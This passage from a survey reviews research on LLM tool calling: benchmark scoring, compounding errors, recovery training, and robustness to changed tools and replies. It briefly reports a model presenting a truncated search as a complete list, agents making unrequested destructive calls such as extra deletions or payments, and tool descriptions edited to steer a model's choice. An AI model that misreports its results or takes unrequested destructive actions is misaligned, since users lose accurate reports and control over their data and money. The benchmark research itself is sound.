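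The effect is larger in *NESTFUL* (Basu, Abdelaziz and colleagues, 2024), a set of more than 1,800 problems in which the output of one call becomes an argument of a later one. Most are mathematical word problems, and every call can be run. GPT-4o reproduced the whole reference sequence on 28% of problems but reached the right answer with valid calls on 60%. Assuming that every sequence matching the reference also gave the right answer, 44% of those that differed from it were successful.

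One of the problems is to find the radius of a circle that covers half of a square poster. The reference solution computes the poster's area, divides it by 2, divides the result by π and takes the square root. Dividing by π first gives the same radius. Yu and colleagues use a version in which the model is given the problem, the area and a tool called `divide`, and must supply the arguments. Both 2 and π are reasonable divisors at that point, but only 2 counts as correct under exact match.

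Exact match rejects fewer good calls on other benchmarks. Ma and colleagues had two people check 100 arguments from ComplexFuncBench that differed from the reference. They confirmed that 97 were wrong, judged that 2 could also be correct and could not decide on one, so the low scores on ComplexFuncBench mostly reflect real failures. The references can also be wrong. Agarwal and colleagues found incorrect functions and values among the reference answers of CONFETTI, a set of 506 conversational items, and corrected them before using it.

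### Conventions that the schema leaves out

A model may also fail because it hasn't been shown the benchmark's answer format. In NESTFUL, answers refer to an earlier result by a label, such as `$var_0.result$`, instead of copying the number. Basu and colleagues believed that none of their 18 open models had seen this notation in training, so they always included at least one worked example. Going from one example to three raised DeepSeek-V3's full-sequence matches from 9% to 29%. Mixtral-8x22B's rate of correct final answers rose from 7% to 30% when it could make one call at a time and see each result, without using labels. Seeing the results probably accounts for some of that gain.

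The zero-shot prompt that Yu and colleagues use has the same problem. It tells the model to use either a label or the actual value, following the convention shown in the examples or context, but it provides no examples. Claude Opus 4.7 got 33.4% of the NESTFUL calls right with this prompt and 42.0% with three examples. Not knowing the convention therefore explains some of its errors, though probably not most of them.

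Benchmarks also differ on which language argument values should be in. If a user asks in German about the weather in Köln, the model could pass "Köln" or "Cologne". *When the API Speaks the Wrong Language* (2026) checks that values are in the user's language, while *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (2026) describes tools that accept only English values. A schema that declares the city as a string allows both. Anthropic's developer guide *Define tools* recommends adding examples when a schema leaves such conventions unspecified, because examples show when to include optional arguments, which formats to use and how to structure complicated arguments.

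Results for four frontier models (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7, Qwen-3.6-Plus and DeepSeek-V4-Pro) give a rough idea of how much such conventions matter. The table shows their average exact match in the study by Yu and colleagues, alongside that of Qwen3-8B after probe-filtered training.

| Benchmark | Frontier, zero-shot | Frontier, three examples | Trained Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ParamBench | 34% | 38% | 29% |
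| NESTFUL | 29% | 35% | 38% |
| ComplexFuncBench | 39% | 45% | 45% |
| BFCL | 41% | 63% | 76% |
| xLAM | 82% | 84% | 82% |
| Seal-Tools | 77% | 79% | 82% |
| API-Bank | 69% | 72% | 81% |
| Average | 53% | 60% | 62% |

Three examples close about three quarters of the zero-shot gap between the frontier models and the trained 8B model. A frontier model can learn little besides conventions from three examples, so most of that gap is probably due to conventions. But the examples remove only about a seventh of all the frontier models' errors, and nearly a third of that improvement comes from GPT-5.4 on BFCL, where it scored 5.7% without examples because software could not parse its output.

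Three examples don't reveal every convention, so this estimate may be too low. On BFCL, the trained 8B model is still 13 points ahead of the frontier models with examples, and it seems unlikely to understand the requests better. The scoring there also seems unusually strict. The instruction-tuned Qwen3-8B gets 53.9% in native mode, but it scored 88.8% in the comparison of 18 open models, even though it sometimes had to choose the tool as well. The two studies may have used different BFCL items, but giving the model the tool should have made the task easier.

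## Reading results and continuing over several calls

Suppose a user writes "If it's going to rain in Oslo tomorrow, cancel my outdoor lunch and let Anna know." The model has to check the weather and, if rain is forecast, find the lunch in a calendar, cancel it by its ID and send Anna a message. It can get much of the information it needs, such as the forecast and the lunch's ID, only from the tools' results.

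The model has to keep track of what its own calls have changed, since a second attempt to cancel the same lunch will fail. If the calendar shows two lunches, it has to detect that the request doesn't specify which one to cancel. An error message may mean that it should correct the call, repeat it or give up. It also has to continue until it has told Anna, then stop.

A successful call can still mislead a model that reads the result carelessly. Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues at Surge AI describe such a case in *EnterpriseBench CORECRAFT* (2026). A user asked GPT-5.2 for all of a product's orders in November. The model limited its search to ten results and got exactly ten, going back only to 18 November. It reported them as the full list.

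But models don't always need to study every result before continuing. In *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?*, Otani, Bhutani and colleagues (2026) compared models that chose one call at a time with models that planned all their calls first and replanned only when one failed. On questions about databases and documents, the two methods were about equally accurate, and planning ahead used a third to a half as many tokens. The tasks were well defined, and a failed call was usually easy to detect because it returned nothing useful. A model that replans only when a call fails would miss the truncated list of orders.

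### How errors compound

The arithmetic is the same as for several arguments in one call: a model that gets each step right with probability $p$ completes $n$ steps with probability $p^n$, if errors are independent and any one of them ruins the task. Ten steps at 97% each succeed 74% of the time, and ten at 90% succeed only 35% of the time. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this around to find the task length at which the success rate falls to one half:

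$$n_{1/2} = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln p}.$$

That is about 7 steps at 90%, 23 at 97% and 69 at 99%. A difference of a few points on single calls can therefore matter a lot on long tasks.

The formula can underestimate how often models complete tasks, because models sometimes recover from errors. Agarwal and colleagues found that up to 45% of a model's correct turns on BFCL included a failed call. The estimate can also be too low because tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose a model gets every step right on half of its tasks and 80% of steps right on the other half. It averages 90% per step, but it completes 55% of ten-step tasks rather than the 35% the formula predicts, because its errors are concentrated in the hard half.

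Such differences complicate a debate about how quickly agents fail. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Ord suggested that an agent's risk of failure stays constant through a task, so that doubling the task's length squares the probability of success. But in 2026 Ord concluded that the risk declines as the task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) points out that comparing many tasks of different lengths can't establish this decline. The failure rate can seem to fall only because the agent has already failed the hard tasks, leaving mostly easy ones.

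The formula can also overestimate success, because a model's accuracy may fall as the conversation continues. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary of words and numbers and asked them to keep a running total as new words arrived. The task required no planning or outside knowledge. Even when the researchers filled the history with correct answers, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, and it fell further when they put errors into the history. Larger models were no less prone to this further drop, but models that reasoned before answering largely avoided it.

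A model that has just made a mistake is less likely to get the next step right. This matters when the model can still recover, since later errors make no difference if the first already ruined the task. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an analysis of 2,518 runs in which agents seldom noticed their mistakes and often failed to recover after one. It also warns that hard tasks may cause both the first error and the later ones.

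### From single requests to conversations on BFCL

In the 2025 paper that introduced BFCL, Patil and colleagues reported that the best models did very well on single-turn calls, while memory, changing decisions and long tasks remained open problems. *Awakening the Sleeping Agent* (2026) shows the same contrast in these scores for two 32B models. The second model, made for mathematical proofs, had almost lost the ability to call tools, and its scores are from after it was retrained on 100 examples of tool use.

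| BFCL category | Qwen3-32B | Retrained proof model |
|---|---|---|
| Simple Python request | 95.8% | 93.5% |
| Multi-turn, basic | 63.5% | 17.5% |
| Multi-turn, tool missing at first | 50.0% | 4.0% |
| Multi-turn, detail missing at first | 38.5% | 4.0% |
| Multi-turn, very long inputs | 33.5% | 7.0% |

Compounding errors explain only part of the drop. The reference solutions to the 200 basic conversations contain 1,142 calls, or 5.7 per conversation. If each call were as easy as a simple Python request, Qwen3-32B would complete about 78% of the conversations and the proof model about 68%. The proof model completes only 17.5%, so it must lack something that single requests don't test.

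Smaller models score lower still. In two 2026 studies, Qwen3-8B got 26% and 29% on the whole multi-turn part. *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* reports 1% for EngGPT2, a 16B model.

BFCL's multi-turn scores also leave out some behaviour that users would care about. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) note in *CAREFUL-Bench* that extra calls don't lower a model's score as long as the final state is right. The scorer doesn't compare the calls themselves, so on some services a model can post the same message twice without penalty. A model can also pass after deleting a file and recreating it. They rescored 11 open models, counting a conversation as failed if it included a destructive call that the user hadn't requested, such as an extra deletion or payment. The leading model's score fell by 14.5 points. Under the official scoring, a model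 that asks for permission fails the turn because the scripted user never replies.

Longer workplace tasks show the contrast more clearly for frontier models. Corecraft simulates a computer parts shop, with 23 tools and more than 2,500 records, including customers and orders. A task counts as solved only if another language model judges that the answer meets every expert-written criterion. In results from early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 30.8% of tasks at its highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.2 solved 29.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 27.2%. Opus 4.6 solved only 22.1% at its ordinary setting, so the amount of reasoning mattered a good deal. Newer models may do considerably better.

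### Too few calls, or the same call again

In *TOOLSCAN*, Kokane, Zhu and colleagues (2024) classified the errors that models make over several calls. Their 150 requests need about six calls on average, and the prompt includes one worked example, so the test is not quite zero-shot. The models are old, so the results are mainly useful as history. Each error score below is 100% minus the number of errors as a percentage of the steps allowed, so higher is better.

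| Model (2024 results) | Tasks solved | Too few calls | Repeated calls | Wrong values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 73% | 84% | 100% | 94% |
| xLAM-7B | 64% | 78% | 98% | 93% |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 40% | 70% | 92% | 62% |
| Llama-3-8B | 27% | 58% | 40% | 42% |
| Mistral-7B | 24% | 49% | 54% | 21% |

Making too few calls was the commonest error on average over all 13 models. It was also the worst score for each of the six most successful ones, but the weaker seven all did worse on something else, such as repeated calls, wrong values or formatting. (Two of those seven are versions of DeepSeek-R1, which the researchers must have added in 2025.)

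GPT models often answered the first part of a request and stopped. When asked for details of the film *Endgame* and where to stream it in the US, GPT-4 looked up the film but not the streaming services. Small models without tool training tended to make the same call over and over, even when it failed, which can use up their steps before the task is finished.

Both problems persist in newer models. In the 2026 test by Xu and colleagues, GPT-5.4 left out required tools more often than it got arguments wrong. Recent work on Qwen3-8B, described below, still reports loops of invalid calls.

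### What a model does with an error message

Repeating a failed call is sometimes right. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of failure. If the failure is temporary, such as a dropped connection, the model should retry the call. If changing an argument would fix the error, the model should correct the call. If the model can't fix the error, as with a missing permission, it should tell the user.

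Models often misjudge whether to repeat a failed call, doing so both too rarely and too often. After a temporary failure, five of six open models with 7 to 35 billion parameters repeated the call in at most 37% of cases. Woo and colleagues also cite a study of models below two billion parameters in which seeing a record of the failed call raised the probability of repeating it from 6% to 54%. A plain description of the failure removed about three quarters of that increase.

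The way an error is presented to the model also affects whether it recovers. Woo and colleagues kept the failed call in the conversation and added a new message with the error and a sentence on what to do next. On ToolMaze, a benchmark with deliberate tool failures, this raised success after explicit errors by 14.2 points for 7–8B models and 10.5 points for 32–70B models. Part of the gain comes from the advice, which tells the model whether to retry. The method made no measurable difference on another benchmark that included silently corrupted replies, which the next section covers.

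Large models seem to recover from failed calls more often than small ones. In *Robust Tool Use via Fission-GRPO*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured how often a model completed a BFCL multi-turn task after at least one failed call. Claude Sonnet 4 did so more than half the time and Qwen3-8B about 20% of the time. Each rate includes only the tasks on which that model made an error, so the two sets of tasks may not be equally hard.

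A model usually completes fewer tasks when it makes more errors, even if it has a chance to correct them. *The Tool Decathlon* (2025), a benchmark also called Toolathlon, found this for most of the models it tested, and most strongly for GPT-5.

### Practising recovery

Ordinary reinforcement learning teaches recovery indirectly. In GRPO, a common method, the model makes several attempts at a request and learns to favour those that score above the group's average. If all the attempts fail with the same score, it learns nothing from them.

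Zhang and colleagues turn such failures into new exercises. They add an error message to the failed attempt and have the model make several new attempts from that point. A second model, which is shown the correct call, writes the message and must describe the fault without giving away the answer. The table shows accuracy on the multi-turn part of BFCL.

| Model | Before training | Ordinary GRPO | With recovery practice |
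|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 7.8% | 17.1% | 20.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 19.4% | 36.4% | 40.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 28.8% | 42.8% | 46.8% |

Most of the gain comes from ordinary reinforcement learning. Recovery practice adds three to four and a half points, which is a small difference for 800 items built from only 200 conversations, but scores rose at all three model sizes. More training doesn't fully explain the increase, since with the same number of updates, the 8B model scored 46.8% with recovery practice and 41.8% without it.

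In one file-management task, the original Qwen3-8B lost track of the current directory and kept retrying invalid commands. After ordinary GRPO, it identified the error but called the file-listing command with a made-up argument. After recovery practice, it searched for the file before trying again.

The training tools were modelled on BFCL's, so some of the improvement may be specific to that test. But recovery practice also helped the 8B model on the retail tasks of TAU-Bench, a customer service simulation, where it scored 51.3%, compared with 39.1% after ordinary GRPO.

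Other training methods give less consistent gains. *Synthesize and Reward* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning added 10.2 points on BFCL's multi-turn part for Qwen3-4B but only 0.9 for Qwen3-8B and 0.1 for Granite-4.1-8B. The researchers had lowered the learning rate after Qwen3-8B's training became unstable, which may have limited how much it could learn. Fine-tuning can also improve multi-turn performance while making a model worse at declining irrelevant requests. In *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), it raised a model's multi-turn score from 21.9% to 26.6%, but the model correctly declined only 75.0% of irrelevant curated requests, down from 88.8%.

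### Trying tools out first

A model can also learn about an unfamiliar tool by using it before starting the task. Gao, Huang and colleagues trained models to do this with a method called ToolMaster, described in *Teaching LLMs to Learn Tool Trialing and Execution through Environment Interaction* (2026). The model first imitates 1,500 examples in which DeepSeek-V3.1 tests the tools, sees how they respond and solves the task, correcting its mistakes along the way. Reinforcement learning on another 800 requests then rewards the model for correct final answers.

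On StableToolBench, a collection of tasks with web APIs, fine-tuning raised Qwen2.5-7B's score from 43.4% to 66.4% and Qwen3-14B's from 54.7% to 71.1%. GPT-4o scored 60.2% without extra training. When trained without the trial-and-correction examples, the 7B model reached 61.5%, so those examples account for about five points of its 23-point gain.

Results on ToolHop, a test that needs chains of calls to different tools, suggest how the method works. Training raised Qwen2.5-7B's score from 16.7% to 37.4%, mainly because fewer calls failed when they ran. The original model gained little from calls beyond the seventh, while the trained model kept finding more correct answers. The extra calls take time, and although a test call to `get_weather` is harmless, some tools are unsafe to try, such as one that cancels the user's lunch.

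### Training in a simulated company

Mehta and colleagues also trained GLM 4.6, an open model with 357 billion parameters, on 1,000 Corecraft tasks. The model attempted each task 16 times, and the reward for each attempt was the share of the experts' criteria that the answer met. Its success rate on 150 unseen Corecraft tasks rose from 25.4% to 36.8%.

The gain carried over to Toolathlon, whose 108 tasks involve 32 applications and take about 20 turns on average:

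| Toolathlon result over three runs | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average success per run | 18.8% | 25.6% |
| Tasks solved at least once | 29.6% | 35.2% |
| Tasks solved every time | 9.3% | 17.6% |

Training improved GLM 4.6's reliability more than it widened the range of tasks the model could solve. Before training, the model succeeded on every run for about a third of the tasks it was able to solve, and afterwards for half of them. The trained model also took more turns, 33 on average instead of 28, perhaps because it checked its work more.

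These figures also show that the compounding formula can give the right average even when its assumptions are wrong. Before training, GLM 4.6 got 91.5% of BFCL's simple requests right. Twenty independent steps at that rate would all succeed 17% of the time, close to the actual average of 18.8%. But if every task had a 17% chance on each run, the model would solve only about 0.5% of them three times in a row. It actually solved 9.3%, because it can do some tasks fairly reliably and most not at all.

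Surge AI, which makes Corecraft, credits the realism and variety of the environment for the transfer. The experiment doesn't test that explanation, because it includes no comparison with a simpler environment. It also covers only one model.

### Whether size matters more over several calls

Small models fall further behind on these longer tasks than on single requests. The table compares models within each family. The Qwen3 figures are for BFCL's curated single requests, without reasoning, and its multi-turn part. The Claude figures are for BFCL single requests and Corecraft.

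| Model | Single requests | Several calls |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 82.8% | 7.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 93.8% | 28.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81.9% | 7.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.4% | 26.4% |

The gap between Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B grows from 11 points in one column to 21 in the other. The gap between the two Claude models grows from under 5 points to 19. The columns come from different studies, but each comparison within a column uses the same test.

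Compounding alone would widen the gap, so these figures don't show that large models have a separate skill. The running-total experiment is better evidence of one, because Qwen3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters were all nearly perfect on the first step, yet the larger ones stayed accurate for more turns. Even the 32B model fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns when it answered without reasoning.

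The effect of size above 8 billion parameters is less clear on real tool tasks. Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B both get about 96% of simple Python requests right, but on BFCL's basic multi-turn conversations the 8B model gets 35.5% right and the 32B model 63.5%. Differences in set-up probably explain some of that gap, because the comparison combines different studies and the developers' own overall scores on BFCL version 3 put the 32B model only two or three points ahead.

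A newer small model can also beat an older large one. On ToolHop, Qwen3-8B scored 38.6% without any extra training, while Qwen2.5-32B scored 20.0%, barely above the 16.7% of Qwen2.5-7B.

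## What happens when tool descriptions, requests or replies change

Most test scores show how often a model succeeds with one wording of a request, one description of each tool and replies that arrive intact. Outside a test, a developer may rename `get_weather`, a user may misspell "Oslo", and the weather service may send only half of its usual reply. A model is brittle if such changes make it fail at tasks that are still solvable. Zheng, Wu and Chang (2026), in *ToolRobustBench*, measure this as a drop in success:

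$$\text{Drop}_f(m) = \text{Clean}(m) - \text{Robust}_f(m).$$

$\text{Clean}(m)$ is the share of unchanged tasks that model $m$ completes. $\text{Robust}_f(m)$ is the share it completes under changes of kind $f$, averaged over light, medium and heavy versions. A model that falls from 98% to 80% has a drop of 18 points. A small drop doesn't show that a model is good at the tasks, since a model that fails every task has a drop of zero.

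### Four kinds of change

Zheng and colleagues wrote 40 simple tools that always return the same result for the same arguments, and used 16 of them in their main test. They made 14 types of change and grouped them by where each one enters the call:

| What changes | Examples |
|---|---|
| Tool interface | A new name, a vaguer description, neighbouring tools that look more alike |
| Request | Hints instead of plain wording, implicit details, distracting context, a contradiction |
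| Runtime | An unavailable service, conflicting results from several attempts, unclear error messages |
| Reply | Renamed or reordered fields, missing fields, wrong values, competing answers |

When a tool fails at runtime or returns a damaged reply, the model has already made the call and has to work out the result from what comes back. A damaged reply may contain no error message, so the model has to detect the problem by itself.

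The seven models were Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4-mini, Qwen-Plus, and two versions each of DeepSeek V4 and Gemini 2.5. Each did 48 unchanged tasks in the set-up for each of the four kinds of change, or 192 runs. It also did 48 tasks for each of the 14 types at three severities, or 2,016 runs. Over seven models, that makes 15,456 records. These are the average success rates:

| What changes | Unchanged | Light | Medium | Heavy | Average under change |
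|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool interface | 99.4% | 99.5% | 91.9% | 84.1% | 91.8% |
| Request | 98.8% | 95.8% | 86.6% | 49.4% | 77.3% |
| Runtime | 97.9% | 95.4% | 60.3% | 50.6% | 68.8% |
| Reply | 95.5% | 62.0% | 52.8% | 21.6% | 45.5% |

Overall, the models completed 97.9% of unchanged tasks. Light changes to the interface, the request or the runtime lowered that rate by at most three percentage points, but light damage to replies lowered it by 33. The best model on tasks with damaged replies, Claude Sonnet 4.6, completed only 57% of them.

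The averages weight light, medium and heavy changes equally. Real traffic probably contains far more light changes than heavy ones, so 45.5% does not predict how often a model will handle a faulty reply in practice.

Success was surprisingly low, at 46%, when the changes affected only the structure of the reply, for example by renaming or reordering its fields, since the information should still have been there. The scorer compares the model's final result with a fixed target, so a model that passed on the right values under the new field names may have failed only because the names differed.

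Two changes together usually did more harm than either alone. In five selected pairs of change types, success averaged 45% at medium severity and 20% at heavy, compared with 62% and 29% for the harder change of each pair alone. Some of this drop is expected because the model has to get past both problems. If the two changes acted independently, multiplying their success rates would give roughly 55% and 21%. The changes therefore seem to make each other worse only at medium severity.

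### Whether the damaged replies were recoverable

The models succeeded on only 14% of tasks with the hardest type of change, which removes fields from the reply. But a model isn't brittle if it fails because the reply no longer contains the answer, which is more likely with this type of change than with the others.

Zheng and colleagues had a human annotator judge, for 60 of these damaged replies, whether the original answer could be recovered from the reply alone. They also counted how many of 144 such tasks at least one model had solved.

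| Severity | Recoverable, at least in part, according to the annotator | Solved by at least one model |
|---|---|---|
| Light | 100% | 48% |
| Medium | 70% | 52% |
| Heavy | 35% | 2% |

The objection fails at light severity, where the annotator could recover something from all 20 replies, yet no model solved more than half of the 48 tasks. It largely holds at heavy severity, where the annotator found nothing recoverable in 13 of 20 replies and the models between them solved one task in 48.

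The annotator's figures also make the test look somewhat better than it is, because they include partial recoveries, while a model got credit only for the complete result. Zheng and colleagues contrast the annotator's overall rate of 68% with the best model's 28% despite this difference in scoring.

Excluding the heavy version of this type would raise average success on damaged replies from 45.5% to about 50%, and excluding all its versions would raise it to 56%. In both cases, damaged replies would still be the hardest of the four kinds of change, but by a smaller margin.

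The other kinds had no such audit. Some heavy changes to requests introduce contradictions. The designers chose one reading as correct, but a real user might have preferred that the model ask a question. The models seldom left out the call, though, so asking for clarification can't explain many of the failures.

### Tracing a failure to its first cause

The error that a scorer sees may only be a consequence of an earlier one. A model that picks the wrong tool after a renaming will often supply the wrong arguments too, and an ordinary error count might list this as an argument problem. *ToolRobustBench* looks for the first cause with fixed rules:

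1. The scorer checks whether there is a call, whether its format is valid, whether the tool exists and is the right one, whether the required arguments are there with the right values, and whether the call succeeded. The first failed check gives the visible error.
2. It compares the visible error with two lists for that kind of change, one of errors that the change should cause directly and one of likely after-effects.
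3. If the error is an after-effect, the scorer goes back to the earliest step that could have caused it.

The visible error differed from the first cause in 64% of failures from runtime faults, 35% of those from changed interfaces, 11% of those from changed requests and almost none of those from damaged replies. When failures from changed interfaces and changed requests were classified by first cause, about 90% in each group came from choosing the wrong tool.

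Two small experiments with GPT-5.4-mini fit that diagnosis. The model got 21 of 30 changed requests right both with and without an instruction to reason carefully about arguments. Putting a clear alias beside each changed tool name raised its score on another 30 tasks from 21 to 30. The alias largely undoes the change, so the second result confirms that the names caused those failures but doesn't show how to handle an unfamiliar name.

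To test the method more directly, Zheng and colleagues checked whether correcting the supposed first cause of each of 98 failures would have rescued the task. It would have in 71 cases (72%), but 48 of those contained only one error, so correcting it was bound to work. The 28 failures with a chain of errors are better evidence, and the correction would have rescued 23 of them. It would have rescued none of the runtime failures, even though the method reassigns the cause most often there. The method's labels are therefore fairly trustworthy for interfaces and requests but not for runtime faults.

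### Rewording the request

Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor (2025), in *On the Robustness of Agentic Function Calling*, had a language model rephrase 200 BFCL requests without changing their meaning. Average accuracy over eight models fell from 94% to 81%. (A ninth, Claude 3.5 Haiku, is left out here because its published scores duplicate GPT-4o-mini's and look like a misprint.)

Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor attribute most of that drop to the scoring. They found that 70% to 90% of the errors on rephrased requests were values that didn't match the reference answer. For example, one request asked about the humidity in "Miami,Florida", and the reference accepted "Miami", "Miami, Florida" or "FL". The rephrased request said "Miami,FL", so models passed "Miami, FL" and were marked wrong.

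A later study, *AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), supports them. It made 22 types of change to 199 tasks from five older benchmarks and tested 21 models. All were open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, except OpenAI's o4-mini. The instructions for rephrasing prohibited changes to places, names, numbers or dates, and rephrasing lowered accuracy by only about 2 points on average. Rewording that keeps the meaning the same therefore probably lowers accuracy by a few points.

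Typing errors lowered accuracy more, by about 8 points on average, and affected every model. Part of the drop may come from another scoring problem. Although the instructions ruled out changes to proper nouns, one request that Zhou and colleagues inspected had a patient's name misspelled as "Jonh" and a doctor's as "Dr. Smmith". A model that copies those names exactly will not match the reference.

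### Names, descriptions and rival tools

Early work focused on the tool's interface. *RoTBench* (2024) made increasingly severe changes to tool names, argument names and descriptions, until some no longer indicated what the tool did. Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor object that developers usually control this wording and have little reason to make it uninformative. Recent models also handle milder changes well. In *ToolRobustBench*, they succeeded 93% of the time both with changed names and with vaguer descriptions.

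Similar tools are a more realistic problem, since a search for relevant tools tends to return several that resemble each other. Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor added about three related tools to the two or three originally supplied with each request. Accuracy fell by 3.5 points on average, with drops ranging from 1 point for Qwen2.5-72B to 7.5 for Granite-3.1-8B. When asked for Manchester United's position in the Premier League, one model called one of the added tools, which returns the whole league table.

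Zhou and colleagues also tested tools that share a name. This happens in practice, and they cite a bug report in which two tool servers registered the same name and OpenAI's agent software froze. Same-name and similar tools together lowered accuracy by about 15 points. That figure is rough, because 51 of the 199 unchanged tasks have no counterpart in most of these tests. One 32B model scored a point higher with the extra tools. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the extra tools helped it tell the options apart, but the different mix of tasks could also explain the rise.

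Misleading names lowered scores the most. Suppose a user wants the weather from the cheapest source, and the list contains `get_weather` and a second tool, `get_weather_Budget`, whose description gives a higher price. Models often chose the second tool because of its name. Misleading names about price lowered scores by about 35 points. When the second tool's name ended in a neutral `_1` instead, scores fell by 25 points, so the misleading word itself accounts for about 10 points of the loss.

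Reasoning may help, because writing it out gives a model a chance to compare the descriptions before it names a tool. On the price test, o4-mini lost 10 points and a 14B model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning lost 20, while Qwen3-14B lost 42 with its reasoning switched off.

Zhou and colleagues report an average drop of about 40 points across all misleading names and descriptions, but this probably overstates the problem. The largest losses came from tests in which the correct tool had an abbreviated name. In their published example, the user asks for a type of gene mutation, and the list contains both `mutation_type.find` and `mut_type.find`. Only the second counts as correct, but the request doesn't mention price or speed, so there is no clear reason for a model to choose it.

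When several tools are equally suitable, the wording of their descriptions can strongly affect which one a model picks. Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs* by editing the descriptions. GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B used a tool with the right edits more than ten times as often as tools with their original descriptions. *BiasBusters* found that, of seven models choosing among equivalent services, some settled on a single provider and others favoured tools that came earlier in the list.

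These results are consistent with the small drops from vaguer or reworded descriptions. In *AgentRobustBench*, paraphrasing the descriptions changed average accuracy by less than half a point, because usually only one tool fitted the request. A preference among equivalent tools may not lower accuracy, since any of them would work. It matters more to the companies that supply the tools, and to users if one of the tools is slower, more expensive or malicious.

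### After a temporary error

To test recovery, Zhou and colleagues intercepted each model's first call and returned an error, such as a timeout or a message that the service was receiving too many requests. The model then had one more turn to make the correct call. Accuracy was about 29 points lower than on unchanged tasks.

One 3B model made no second call in 47% of its failures, often telling the user to try again later. In the other 53%, it called the wrong tool or, more often, slightly changed arguments it should have repeated.

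Some of those failures are debatable. One of the six errors is for invalid or expired user credentials, and repeating the same call is unlikely to fix that. Under Woo and colleagues' distinction, the model should tell the user about such an error, but here it gets no credit for doing so.

Models seem better at judging whether to retry a failed call than at retrying it. In *ToolRobustBench*, seven models correctly stated whether a failed call was worth repeating 95% of the time, but correctly worked out the final result from the mixed feedback 74% of the time. These models are mostly stronger than the ones in *AgentRobustBench*, so the comparison between the two benchmarks is only suggestive.

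Persistence can also be unproductive, because repeating an unchanged search will usually return the same result. Otani and colleagues found that after a failed or empty search, models such as Gemini 3 Flash often repeated exactly the same call. With a search tool that returned only its top result, agents that chose one call at a time made at least one such repeat in 67% of tasks.

### Whether larger models are steadier

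Both 2026 studies include models of different sizes from the same family. For Gemini and DeepSeek, the table compares the Pro version with the cheaper, presumably smaller, Flash version. LoopTool and MUA-RL are models specialised for tool use and built on Qwen3. Each cell lists the smaller model first.

| Models | Study | Unchanged tasks | Changed tasks | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, Pro | Zheng and colleagues | 92.7%, 100% | 66.9%, 74.9% | 25.8, 25.1 |
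| Gemini 2.5 Flash, Pro | Zheng and colleagues | 96.4%, 97.9% | 66.4%, 69.2% | 30.0, 28.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Instruct 1.5B, 3B | Zhou and colleagues | 57.3%, 60.8% | 36.7%, 39.0% | 20.6, 21.8 |
| Qwen3 8B, 32B | Zhou and colleagues | 67.3%, 75.4% | 44.8%, 52.4% | 22.5, 23.0 |
| LoopTool 8B, 32B | Zhou and colleagues | 71.4%, 77.9% | 47.6%, 50.8% | 23.8, 27.1 |
| MUA-RL 8B, 32B | Zhou and colleagues | 67.8%, 68.3% | 47.9%, 52.7% | 19.9, 15.6 |

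The larger model scores higher on changed tasks in all six pairs, but in most pairs this is only because it also scores higher on unchanged tasks. In four pairs, the score drops by nearly the same amount for both sizes. The larger model drops more than the smaller one for LoopTool and less for MUA-RL. With 199 unchanged tasks, differences of three or four points could be chance.

Some differences between models are larger than the totals suggest. DeepSeek V4 Flash lost 36 points to runtime faults, while Pro lost 25. With Qwen3, the larger model lost more after temporary errors, 38 points for the 32B model against 29 for the 8B. Flash seems steadier than Pro on damaged replies, dropping 43 points against 49, but it also started from a lower score, with only 75% right when the replies were intact.

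Granite-3.1-8B, the smallest open model in the study by Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor, had the largest drop in both of their tests. They tested no larger Granite model, so its size may not be the reason.

### Whether fine-tuned models are steadier

Fine-tuning on unchanged examples raises scores on unchanged tasks more than on changed ones. *AgentRobustBench* includes models trained with ToolRL, which uses reinforcement learning on tool calls. This training raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy by 13 points on unchanged tasks but by only 6.5 on changed ones. For Llama-3.2-3B, the gains were 11 and 5 points.

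Results for five versions of Qwen2.5-3B show how much depends on the kind of training:

| Version | Unchanged | All changes | After a temporary error | Misleading names or descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned, no further training | 60.8% | 39.0% | 37% | 16% |
| Supervised fine-tuning, ordinary examples | 59.8% | 26.7% | 2% | 16% |
| Reinforcement learning, ordinary examples | 63.8% | 40.4% | 32% | 19% |
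| Reinforcement learning, half the examples changed | 65.8% | 46.1% | 43% | 29% |
| Reinforcement learning, all examples changed | 64.3% | 46.3% | 41% | 31% |

Supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate correct calls, left accuracy on unchanged tasks about the same but almost eliminated recovery from errors. Testing only unchanged tasks would not have revealed this loss. The model may have learned to write one call and stop, but Zhou and colleagues don't test that explanation.

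The last two rows come from the paper's own method, which trains the model on varied tools and requests. The roughly 4,000 training examples contained typing errors, paraphrases, rival tools and misleading names, but no runtime errors. Training only on changed examples raised overall accuracy on changed tasks by 6 points compared with reinforcement learning on ordinary examples, with no loss on unchanged tasks.

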